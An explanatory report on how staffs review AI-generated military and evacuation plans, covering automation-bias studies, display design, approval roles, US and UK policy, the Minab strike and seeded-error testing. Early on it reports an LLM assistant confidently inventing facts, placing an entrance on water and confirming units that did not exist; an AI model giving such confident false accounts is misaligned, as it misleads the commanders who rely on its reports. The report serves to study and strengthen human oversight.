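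A language-model assistant caused a different problem in an experiment that Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none of whom reported any military experience, had to protect a sensitive site in a simulation. They sent a drone, a patrol boat, guards and an emergency vehicle to investigate and deal with threats. In half of the sessions, an assistant built on OpenAI models suggested the next step and answered questions. The quieter sessions had five threats, one after another, and the busier ones had fourteen, some at the same time.

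| Share of threats | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, with assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |

Participants in the busy sessions investigated about two fewer of the fourteen threats when they had the assistant. The share of threats they resolved was about the same with or without it. An eye tracker showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, which left less time for the map and the incoming reports. They overlooked threats while reading, even though most of the advice seemed sensible to the research team.

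The assistant also invented facts. It put the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and confirmed that more armed units were available when its instructions listed only one. A reviewer who asks such an assistant whether a plan has enough helicopters could get an equally confident wrong answer.

This was a small trial of an early design. The assistant had no information on where the units were, its advice appeared as dense text in a separate window, and the task may have been too simple to need an assistant. Price and colleagues suggest testing experienced people on more realistic scenarios.

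### Do the old findings still apply?

Most of these experiments predate today's AI. The 1994 flight planner searched for routes with an optimisation program, and the missile students worked on paper. Even the models in the 2025 trial (o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o) are far behind the best models of late 2026. The measured error rates therefore do not predict how often a reviewer would miss a bad plan from a current system.

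The 2026 study of tumour images described earlier shows that this tendency persists. The experts in that study gave up correct judgments for wrong advice far less often than the pilots in the automatic group accepted the poor route. But the experts had already judged each image on their own, and the tasks are too different to compare the results directly.

Better software could make the remaining errors harder to catch. If 30 percent of plans are invalid, a reviewer who checks nine plans an hour sees nearly three bad ones in that time and has good reason to stay alert. If 1 percent are invalid, the same reviewer sees one about every eleven hours. The life-support experiments suggest that people who rarely see a failure check less, so reviewers might miss a larger share of the bad plans even though there would be fewer of them.

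The flight planner also failed because it had a forecast but no record of how far the forecast could be wrong. A more capable program would not necessarily solve this problem. A current model might well prompt the user about that uncertainty, but if nobody has reported that a refuelling point is closed, even an excellent model has no way to detect the closure.

### Software that criticises the person's plan

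In a critiquing system, the person proposes a solution and the software looks for faults in it. For the evacuation, an officer would assign the helicopters, and the program might then report that one more patient at B would require a fifth lift and miss the deadline. The officer has to think about the problem before seeing the computer's output, as pilots had to in the sketching version.

Guerlain and colleagues built a program that critiques the work of blood bank technologists as they use a series of tests to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. Technologists mark their conclusions on the screen, and the program warns them if a conclusion conflicts with the test results or if they have skipped a standard step. In an experiment published in 1999, technologists who received these warnings made far fewer wrong identifications than those who used the program with the warnings switched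 off.

That is good evidence that a critic can help skilled people, but not that criticising works better than proposing, because the comparison group received neither. Cummings and Guerlain cite an earlier study of blood-bank software as further evidence that people pay less attention to contradictory information once a program has recommended an answer.

A critic can also cause errors of omission, because the officer may assume the plan is sound when the critic raises no objection. The critic should therefore report what it could not test, as a feasibility check should. For example, it could report, "There is no information on the refuelling point, which this plan uses three times."

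Having staff draft a plan and software critique it is also impractical for large plans. A person can assign three helicopters in a few minutes, but nobody can draft a day's air missions by hand. The staff could still draft the parts where an error would do the most harm, such as the choice of targets, and leave the tanker schedule to the optimiser.

### The reviewer's own estimate first

The simplest way to keep a suggestion from shaping a reviewer's view is to show it later. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that poor suggestions in the 1997 flight-planning study seemed to affect people less when they had first explored the problem themselves. The time-pressure experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on which order is better for people in a hurry.

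Writing a complete plan would take the reviewer too long, and the Oakland flight shows that the result might not be very good. A much shorter estimate can still be useful. Before opening the helicopter plan, the reviewer could write down which station will be hardest to clear by the deadline and what each trip there needs. A reviewer who has written "C: long flight, fuel on the way" is likely to look for the fuel stop in the plan.

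The estimate has to come from the mission and the map. If the reviewer starts from the software's summary, its omissions will carry over.

### One plan or several

Layton and colleagues suggested showing the best route of each kind, for instance one north of a storm and one south of it, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this, and they warned that people might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the displayed routes was poor.

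The missile experiment supports the warning. Students in the experiment saw three ranked candidates and still made more errors when the ranking was wrong. When options are ranked, people can pick the top one and skip the comparison that the extra options were meant to encourage. Showing the options in no particular order, with their differences marked, might work better.

The options also have to differ in what they depend on. Three helicopter plans that all use the forward refuelling point would fail together. The staff should ask the software for the best plan and for the best plan that works without the least certain fact:

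| | One helicopter per station | Shared trips to C |
|---|---|---|
| Finish if refuelling point is open | 5.25 h | 5.5 h |
| Finish if refuelling point is closed | 7.5 h | 6 h |
| Relies on the point being open | Yes | No |

The reviewer can now see that avoiding dependence on the refuelling point adds 15 minutes. Reading two plans chosen this way takes longer than reading one, but much less time than reading the 300 solutions per problem that some tools produced in the Air Force experiment.

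### Gaps beside the actions they affect

The flight planners made some errors because they did not look at information that was available. Some pilots never opened the wind map, although it was one click away. Others planned the first part of the flight with the forecast weather on the screen, apparently mistaking it for current conditions. Layton and colleagues concluded that giving people more kinds of data does not ensure that they use the right data at the right time. They recommended combining related information in one display and making it obvious what each display shows.

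For an incomplete plan, this means putting each doubtful fact in the same row as the action that needs it:

| Minute | Action | Needs | Last confirmed | If this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take off for C | Helicopter fit to fly | This morning | Flights to C wait for another helicopter |
| 25 | Refuel at forward point | Point open | **Never** | Last ten patients arrive 90 minutes late |
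| 40 | Land at C | Landing site usable | Yesterday | No patients leave C by air |

A separate page of data warnings could contain the same facts, but the reviewer would have to open it and work out which warning affects which flight. Participants in the life-support studies often skipped this kind of checking.

None of these experiments tested this exact layout. It could also fail if the software marked every fact as doubtful, because reviewers would soon ignore the marks. The software can use the age limits and break-even values described earlier to mark only facts that are past their limit and could change the plan.

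Reviewers should also be able to change a doubtful fact and see how the plan changes. Weasel, the program that Hayes and colleagues built to help military analysts list what an enemy might do, shows some of its assumptions as tick boxes. An analyst can switch off the rule that the enemy will defend every approach and see which new possibilities appear. The developers had watched experts become fixed on assumptions, often unspoken ones, and forget to question them when the situation changed. With a box labelled "refuelling point open", the reviewer could find the late patients in a few seconds without first suspecting the problem.

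### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score is meant to show how likely the software's answer is to be right, but its meaning depends on which uncertainties the software included. Suppose the software allows for small delays in each flight and reports 99 percent confidence that the evacuation will meet its deadline, but assumes that the refuelling point is open. If the chance of closure is actually 30 percent, and closure would make the evacuation miss its deadline, the real chance of success is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69 percent.

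The circles in the missile experiment had this weakness. They accurately showed how well each missile met the formula's criteria, but those criteria left out the decisive intelligence, so a black circle could mark the wrong missile. A single score for the whole plan would be worse, because it would not show which part was doubtful. The display should instead give the condition with the number, such as "99 percent if the refuelling point is open, 0 percent if it is closed".

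Explanations have a mixed record. Showing more of the software's reasoning improved accuracy in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment on uncrewed vehicles. Price's participants could ask their assistant for reasons at any time, but they averaged only about one specific question per session, and reading its text took their attention from the site. A fluent explanation can also repeat the plan's error. "The helicopter refuels on the way because station C is beyond its normal range" gives a sensible reason for the stop but no evidence that fuel is available there.

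The most useful explanation for a reviewer would be a short description of what would change the software's choice. A reviewer can read "This plan is best unless the refuelling point is closed" in a few seconds, then phone to check whether the point is open. A page on how the optimiser compared thousands of schedules takes much longer to read and mainly helps the people who maintain the optimiser.

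### Questions the reviewer must answer

Software can also block approval until the reviewer answers a question. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related measures in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people doing a nutrition task. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants most disliked the designs that reduced this reliance the most, so a staff cannot depend on user ratings to choose a display.

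The software should ask questions that reviewers can't answer without checking the data. A reviewer can answer "Have you checked the data? Yes/No" with one click, without checking anything. To answer "Who last reported that the refuelling point was open, and when?", the reviewer has to find a report or admit that there is none. The software should leave the answer blank, because a reviewer could accept a suggested answer without checking it.

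The questions also have to change with the plan. If every plan comes with the same five questions, reviewers will learn to answer them from memory. One or two questions about that plan's highest-ranked gaps would be harder to answer by habit.

All these measures take time, and a few seconds per plan can matter when a reviewer is already busy. The table applies the earlier queue formula to one reviewer whose checks average six minutes. The added times are assumptions.

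| Added to each check | Average wait at five plans per hour | Average wait at nine plans per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 min | 54 min |
| Two questions, 30 seconds in all | 8 min | More than 4 h |
| The reviewer's own estimate, 2 minutes | 16 min | Grows without limit |

At five plans per hour, the reviewer has time for either measure. At nine, even 30 seconds more per plan is too much unless it replaces other work. It may, since a reviewer who sees the doubtful fact beside the fuel stop no longer has to search the records for it. Otherwise, the staff need a second reviewer, or they can require the estimate only for plans that could kill people or are irreversible, and use the two questions for the rest.

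## Who may approve, stop and override

A reviewer who finds a serious gap needs the authority to hold the plan, or quick access to someone who has it. Before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer doubted the target's location and told the military staff, but could not stop the attack. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site could not stop that strike either, and the note the analyst wrote about them never reached the commanders.

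### Five roles

A reliable check needs at least five roles, and the person in each must be able to see certain information and take certain actions.

| Role | Must see | Must be able to do | In the evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Every doubt that anyone has raised about the record | Correct the record or mark it as doubtful | Duty officer of the fuel unit |
| Reviewer | The plan, its source records and the feasibility results | Hold all or part of the plan | An officer who did not draft the plan |
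| Approving commander | The remaining gaps and the harm each could do | Approve, amend or reject, and accept a known risk | Commander of the evacuation |
| Legal adviser | The evidence behind each legal classification, with its date | Object, and take the objection to a higher headquarters | Lawyer who checks whether the flights may cross a neutral country |
| Outside officer | Everything the reviewer sees, and any objections the planners rejected | Stop the plan until the commander decides in writing | Senior doctor from another headquarters |

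The data owner should be able to mark a record as doubtful before knowing the correct value. The planner can then treat the fact as unknown until somebody establishes it. Without a named owner, a reviewer who finds an error can fix only the current plan, and the next plan will repeat the error.

Of the five, only the commander may accept a known risk, because the commander answers for the result. To do so, the commander has to see the risk. A commander who sees "all checks complete" and approves the helicopter plan has unknowingly accepted a 30 percent chance of ten late patients.

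Legal advisers can also approve a bad plan in good faith. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the Minab strike, explains that US doctrine places a military lawyer in the targeting process at each level of command. But a lawyer working from an outdated classification will confirm that a "naval facility" is a lawful target. The lawyer needs to know who last looked at the building and when.

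The fifth person should work outside the planning team and not report to the chief planner, because planners have a deadline and a stake in their own work. This officer's power should also be narrow, because an officer who could rewrite the plan would soon become one of the planners.

Giving more people the power to stop a plan means that more sound plans will be stopped by mistake. Suppose the data owner, reviewer, lawyer and outside officer each wrongly stop 2 percent of sound plans, independently of one another. Together they would wrongly stop nearly 8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴), or about one plan every hour and a half at nine plans per hour. To limit the delay, anyone who stops a plan should name the fact in doubt and the answer that would settle it, and the stop should cover only the actions that depend on that fact. A stop on a strike can last until the commander lifts it, but a stop on an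 evacuation needs an end time because patients may die while they wait.

If a small headquarters cannot spare five people, one officer can hold two roles, as long as nobody reviews their own plan. Each role also needs a deputy, because a plan may arrive in the middle of the night.

### Overriding a data warning

Sometimes a commander is right to go ahead despite a warning. The staff may have better evidence than the database, or waiting may be more dangerous than acting. The system should allow this, but only if a named person gives a reason and the system keeps a record. For the refuelling point, the record might look like this:

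| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Warning | No report from the refuelling point since yesterday |
| Actions affected | All three trips to C |
| What the staff tried | Two radio calls to the fuel unit, no answer |
| Reason for going ahead | A pilot landed there at 08:40 and refuelled |
| Who decided, and when | Name and rank, 09:20 |
| Valid until | 09:52, when the pilot's report passes its age limit |

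Naming one person makes that person consider the warning, which nobody might do if a whole staff shared the decision. The written reason shows whether the decision was based on better evidence or on a need to hurry. Hurry can be a good reason, but the entry should then state what harm a delay would do. The record lets the next shift see that the point was confirmed only until 09:52. The age limit here is the 1.2 hours calculated earlier for accepting a 1 percent chance of a wrong record.

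Nobody has published who bypassed which database warnings before the Minab strike, or why. In a letter of 13 July, 25 U.S. senators asked for the full investigation and a plan to prevent a repetition (U.S. Senate, 2026). They pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, although the warnings were reportedly ignored because of haste.

Officers should have to write a separate entry for each warning they override on a strike target, rather than dismiss them all with one click. If 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning and each entry takes three minutes to write, the entries take 20 hours of work, or four hours each for five officers. That is little time to spend on strikes that nobody can undo. For reversible actions, such as sending a convoy that the staff can recall, one entry could cover a group of similar warnings.

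The same discipline should apply to doubts that people raise. Kaine (2026), a senator from Virginia, asked the Pentagon on 24 July how analysts can formally report concerns about a target and how those concerns are reviewed. He notes in his letter that the staff kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst's warning. A better system would attach each concern to the target's record and keep it open until a named person closed it with evidence. Later reviewers would then have to read the concern before revalidating the site.

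Some commanders may fear, with some reason, that a signed override will be used against them. According to Just Security's analysis of the strike, a war crimes prosecution is unlikely without evidence of intent, but dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. Negligence can be enough for that offence. A commander therefore gains little protection by not reading the warnings, and a good reason written down at the time is better evidence of care than an explanation given months later.

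### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on which sources that person uses. Suppose a set of plans contains 100 errors. Thirty come from a stale database that both reviewers use, so neither can detect them. Each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the other 70. Both miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 70 = 2.8 of those, so about 33 errors get through.

If all 100 errors had been visible and the reviewers fully independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 would have got through. The calculation for one reviewer and for other arrangements is similar:

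| Arrangement | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer using the shared database | 44 |
| Two reviewers using the shared database | 33 |
| Three reviewers using the shared database | 31 |
| Two reviewers, one with an independent source | 9 |

The last row uses an assumed miss rate of one fifth for the reviewer with the independent source. The first reviewer misses 44 of the 100 errors, and the second misses a fifth of those. Giving the second reviewer a different source therefore prevents 24 more errors, while adding a third reviewer with the old source prevents about two.

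Even on the visible errors, two reviewers may not work independently, because each may relax knowing that the other is also checking. If each misses about 45 percent of these errors, together they miss about 20 percent (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one careful reviewer who works alone and takes full responsibility. If each misses more than that, the pair does worse than the single reviewer.

Experiments suggest this is a real danger. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions.

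Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of those received an independent check. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among the doses that required double-checking, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The study provides little evidence about independent checks, because the nurses made so few of them.

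Military staffs can try to avoid this by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has finished. They can also give each reviewer a different question. One might trace the records while the other telephones the units.

Double-checking also uses up the time that a second reviewer would save. Two reviewers who split nine plans per hour are each busy 45 percent of the time, but if both check every plan, that rises to 90 percent and plans wait much longer. As a compromise, both can check the two most serious plans each hour and split the rest, which keeps each reviewer busy about 55 percent of the time.

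### Does Directive 3000.09 cover planning tools?

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

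According to an official summary from the U.S. Department of War, autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". People who authorise their use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that "appropriate levels" has no formal definition. The US government said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

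The directive does not clearly cover software that recommends a plan and leaves the attack to people. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. The directive might apply to the missile in a strike plan but not to the program that put a building on the target list. It might not apply to the helicopter plan, which involves no weapon.

This may change because President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No news of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

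The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill names operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, called this a "big change", which implies that the present directive does not cover such tools. Even the House wording might not cover the helicopter plan, since an evacuation is not a use of force.

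Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares that text with the Senate's. The Senate version would give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility", defined partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force. It would also require training in how to question or override AI output, and would set up a repository for failure reports.

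Several separate Senate bills come closer to the roles and records described above:

| Sponsor | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Adam Schiff | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Additional human review of uncertain or unusual outputs |
| Mark Kelly | Retention of records on targeting decisions |

None of them specifies how much time or information the human needs. Just Security also notes that they give little guidance on what the records must contain. A file with only the final approval would meet a loose requirement but not show whether anyone saw a data warning.

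The House and Senate were preparing to vote on their versions in July. Negotiators then have to agree on a single text, which usually passes in December or January, so any of these provisions could still change or be dropped. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

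### Which targeting steps are optional

American targeting doctrine applies whether or not the staff use AI. It divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of the damage. Just Security's legal analysis places the likely failure at Minab in the second phase, target development, when staff confirm that a proposed target is a lawful military objective. The doctrine requires current data and directs targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than accept a database's classification. Targeting officers, lawyers and commanders share responsibility with the agency that supplied the data.

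The Decoder describes vetting, the formal check of the intelligence on a target, as optional. Popular Science's older article *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that a 2016 manual requires vetting before intelligence agencies can approve a target. The two accounts can both be correct if a commander may strike without the agencies' approval.

A commander may be free to skip formal vetting but must still verify the target. Vetting is done by a separate team, which is more likely to find an error than the officers who proposed the target. If a commander skips it, the override record should include who verified the intelligence instead.

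Staff may still be able to vet targets when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) defined a timeframe for "expedited" vetting and required staff to cite their sources in an electronic folder for each target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's warning that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. The Pentagon may have revised the manual since, and much of its current targeting guidance is not public.

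### The British policy

The United Kingdom's main policy, JSP 936, is broader than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence issued version 1.1 of its first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the policy covers digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones. A program that allocates helicopters therefore appears to be covered, although it controls no weapon.

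AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists its principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy also covers governance, safety and assurance throughout a system's life. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

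These officers oversee how the ministry develops and uses its systems, which is different from checking an individual plan. A planning tool could meet every requirement when it entered service and still use an outdated fuel record a year later, so a British headquarters would also need its own reviewer and someone with the power to stop a plan.

### The duty to verify a target

International law already requires a check on attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A headquarters can meet this last obligation only if the person who discovers that the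 target is not military can reach someone able to stop the attack.

The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security describes the duty of verification as part of customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty. Customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The treaty also requires an attacker who is in doubt about a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, to presume that it is civilian.

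What is feasible depends on the situation, including the time and resources available. A staff that has planned a strike on a fixed building for weeks can usually order new satellite images, while a crew under fire cannot. In Just Security's view, using data several years old is hard to reconcile with the duty when public satellite images show a building's civilian use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

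If software can compare a target list with public maps in minutes, that check becomes feasible under this standard for almost any planned strike. But a commander might argue that AI produces targets too quickly for anyone to verify each one. This argument is weak if the commander chose the pace and could have attacked fewer targets on the first day, but stronger if the enemy set the pace, as in missile defence.

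Under US doctrine, an honest mistake does not automatically break the law, because a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful is enough. Whether the belief was reasonable depends partly on how the staff checked it and whether they ignored a warning. Article 57 does not apply to the evacuation because it is not an attack. The evacuation plan still needs a check because of the duty to the patients and the staff's own rules.

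### Is approval enough?

Officials stress that human commanders decide. The White House memorandum bases trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". The advantages of this rule are that one identifiable person decides and can be punished, and that it works with any kind of software. Detailed controls could also delay useful tools. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning "begs for legislative oversight", but warned that needless constraints could lead to missed opportunities.

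Critics reply that a person can approve a plan without controlling it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough. They appear to have spoken at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, where the witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

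Just Security doubts that operators have meaningful control if they approve only a system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. It cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, an AI targeting system, as though they were human decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turns faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and leaves fewer chances to verify it.

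The officials and the critics are partly answering different questions. The officials' rule establishes who is responsible for a strike, while the critics doubt that this person had a fair chance to notice a mistake. A commander can be fully responsible for a decision while knowing almost nothing about the record behind it.

How fair that chance was depends heavily on staffing. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven workflows had helped to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war. One person approving every target without sleeping would have had less than three minutes for each. Fourteen people in 12-hour shifts could have spent about 20 minutes on each. The government has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to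 the actual time.

Clark also warned that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan, whereas conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, cites an Army corps whose fire support staff used AI to do with 20 people what had needed significantly more in the Iraq War. The people no longer needed might have included the one person who knew that a fuel point had closed. A formal reviewer replaces some of that knowledge, but only by talking to the units.

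According to the publisher's foreword, the monograph's central problem is when commanders should trust conclusions that machines support. Past accuracy is a common reason to trust a system, and Pfaff accepts it for a program that identifies tanks, because people can check the program's answers against the images. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and the result may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and a successful one may have relied on a false pattern in the data. Trusting a plan because it matches an officer's experience can also reinforce the officer's biases.

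He proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment. He divides this fit into representation, inference and adaptation. Applied to the evacuation, the measures might lead to these questions:

| Measure | Question for the evacuation |
|---|---|
| Representation | Does the display show that nobody has confirmed the refuelling point? |
| Inference | Does the system help staff consider that the point may be silent because it has closed? |
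| Adaptation | After a crew finds the point closed, does the next plan use the correction? |

This is more useful to a commander than a record of past successes. A hundred evacuations flown while the refuelling point was open are almost no guide to the first one after it closes. But the approach is harder to turn into a rule, because a system can fit one operation well and another badly, and a busy commander cannot study the whole arrangement before each approval. The commander would have to rely on earlier assessments of the system and on the reviewer's list of what is still unconfirmed.

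Officers also lack a clear standard for approving AI recommendations. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine does not say what standard applies to a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in under 90 seconds. Until armies set one, a commander could at least require each plan to list who checked the deciding fact and the time of the last observation. Reading those two entries takes a few seconds, and if either is blank, the commander knows what to ask for before approving the plan.

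## Testing whether the check works

A headquarters can test whether its reviewers catch errors by putting known mistakes, called seeded errors, into some plans and counting how many the reviewers find. Giving reviewers enough time, clear displays and the power to stop a plan does not show whether they catch errors. Most of the evidence on this method comes from hospitals and airports, because the validity rates from the Air Force's DASH experiments describe the plans rather than the reviewers' performance.

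### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 plans, of which 30 are bad, and each approves 97 percent. One stops exactly the 30 bad plans. The other stops 30 plans at random and so, despite having the same approval rate, lets through about 29 of the 30 bad plans on average.

A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. An approval rate of 100 percent is the clearest warning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides software with a measurable error rate is not reviewing its output.

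A check can end in four ways, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport screeners. For plans they are:

| | Reviewer stops the plan | Reviewer approves the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | Catch | Miss |
| Good plan | False rejection | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of bad plans that the reviewer stops, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good plans that the reviewer stops. A staff needs to measure both, because a reviewer who stops every plan has a perfect catch rate. When bad plans are rare, false rejections can outnumber correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 plans are bad, a reviewer who catches 8 of them and wrongly stops 10 percent of the rest will stop 107 plans, of which only about one in 13 is bad.

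A hospital study shows how much these rates can vary by type of error. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a program that plans radiotherapy automatically after a user types in the dose and the margin (the width of the safety border around the tumour). They produced 20 plans, five of them from wrong entries, and asked five physicists to review them as usual without seeing the entry form. By the paper's count, the physicists caught 80 percent of the wrong doses, and they never flagged a correct dose.

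Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct margins. Reporting only the average catch rate of 60 percent would hide both problems. The plans with wrong margins also looked sound by their own figures, because they delivered enough dose to the area inside the wrong margin, just as the helicopter plan meets its deadline if the refuelling point is open.

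The score should depend on what the reviewer does with the plan. In a related study, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one therapist pointed out every error in a set of scans but was distracted by the surroundings and approved them all.

### Building the test

The testers start with plans whose right answer they know, such as old plans with a recorded outcome or new ones written for the test. They copy the knowledge base, remove or age selected records in the copy, and let the software plan again. The error then works its way into the plan as a real one would. For the evacuation, they could seed one error for each kind of gap:

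| Kind of gap | What the testers change | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Delete the stock at the refuelling point, so the software assumes a full tank | Ask the fuel unit how much it has |
| Stale record | Replace this morning's report on C's landing site with last week's | Ask for a new report |
| Missing constraint | Delete the rule that stretchers reduce a lift to nine patients | Ask the crews about stretchers |
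| Absent object | Remove an enemy battery near the route to C | Compare the route with the latest intelligence |
| Fact in an unreadable system | Record the closure of the refuelling point only in the fuel unit's log | Call the fuel unit |

A careful reviewer must have some way to discover each error. For the error in the last row, a tester who knows about the closure must answer the fuel unit's telephone. If nobody the reviewer could reach knows the relevant fact, testers can't learn anything about the reviewer from a missed error.

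The testers write the answer key before anyone sees the plans. For many gaps in the data, the right answer is to hold the plan and ask one question, so approving it and rejecting it outright can both be wrong. A second expert should also look for errors in the plans labeled as good. Otherwise the testers might count a correct objection as a false rejection.

Making the errors hard enough takes several attempts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI models found nearly all of the first set because the errors were too basic, so he began deleting sentences as well as altering them. The best single system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In the hazard test, too, no physicist noticed that a scan had missing slices. A military test that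 contains only visible mistakes, such as a helicopter with 12 patients on board, would therefore overstate how well reviewers find gaps.

During the test, reviewers should have their usual displays, interruptions and shift lengths, and plans should arrive at the operational rate, because results at twenty minutes per plan reveal little about how reviewers perform at six. A catch rate means little without a record of how much checking went into it. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked company accounts and could look up a limited number of lines in the original statements. It caught none of the seeded errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine.

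### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, the staff might conclude that they never miss one. But suppose that their true miss rate is m. The chance that they catch 60 in a row is

(1 − m)⁶⁰

which equals 5 percent when m is 4.9 percent. Reviewers who miss about one error in twenty would therefore still get a perfect score in about one test out of twenty. Statisticians call 4.9 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of seeded errors.

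| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row matters because 60 errors spread evenly over the five kinds of gap give only 12 of each kind. Even if reviewers catch all 12 absent objects, they could still be missing a fifth of absent objects in general. If they miss three of the 60 errors, the measured miss rate is 5 percent, but its upper bound is 12 percent.

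Whether a 5 percent miss rate is good enough depends on how often the software is wrong. A reviewer who checks nine plans per hour over a 12-hour shift sees 108 plans. If 1 percent of the plans are bad, a reviewer with a 5 percent miss rate approves a bad one roughly every 19 shifts. If 30 percent are bad, the reviewer approves one or two bad plans per shift.

### What airports have learned

Many airports seed errors into daily work with a system called threat image projection. It inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it, since the bag might also contain a real weapon.

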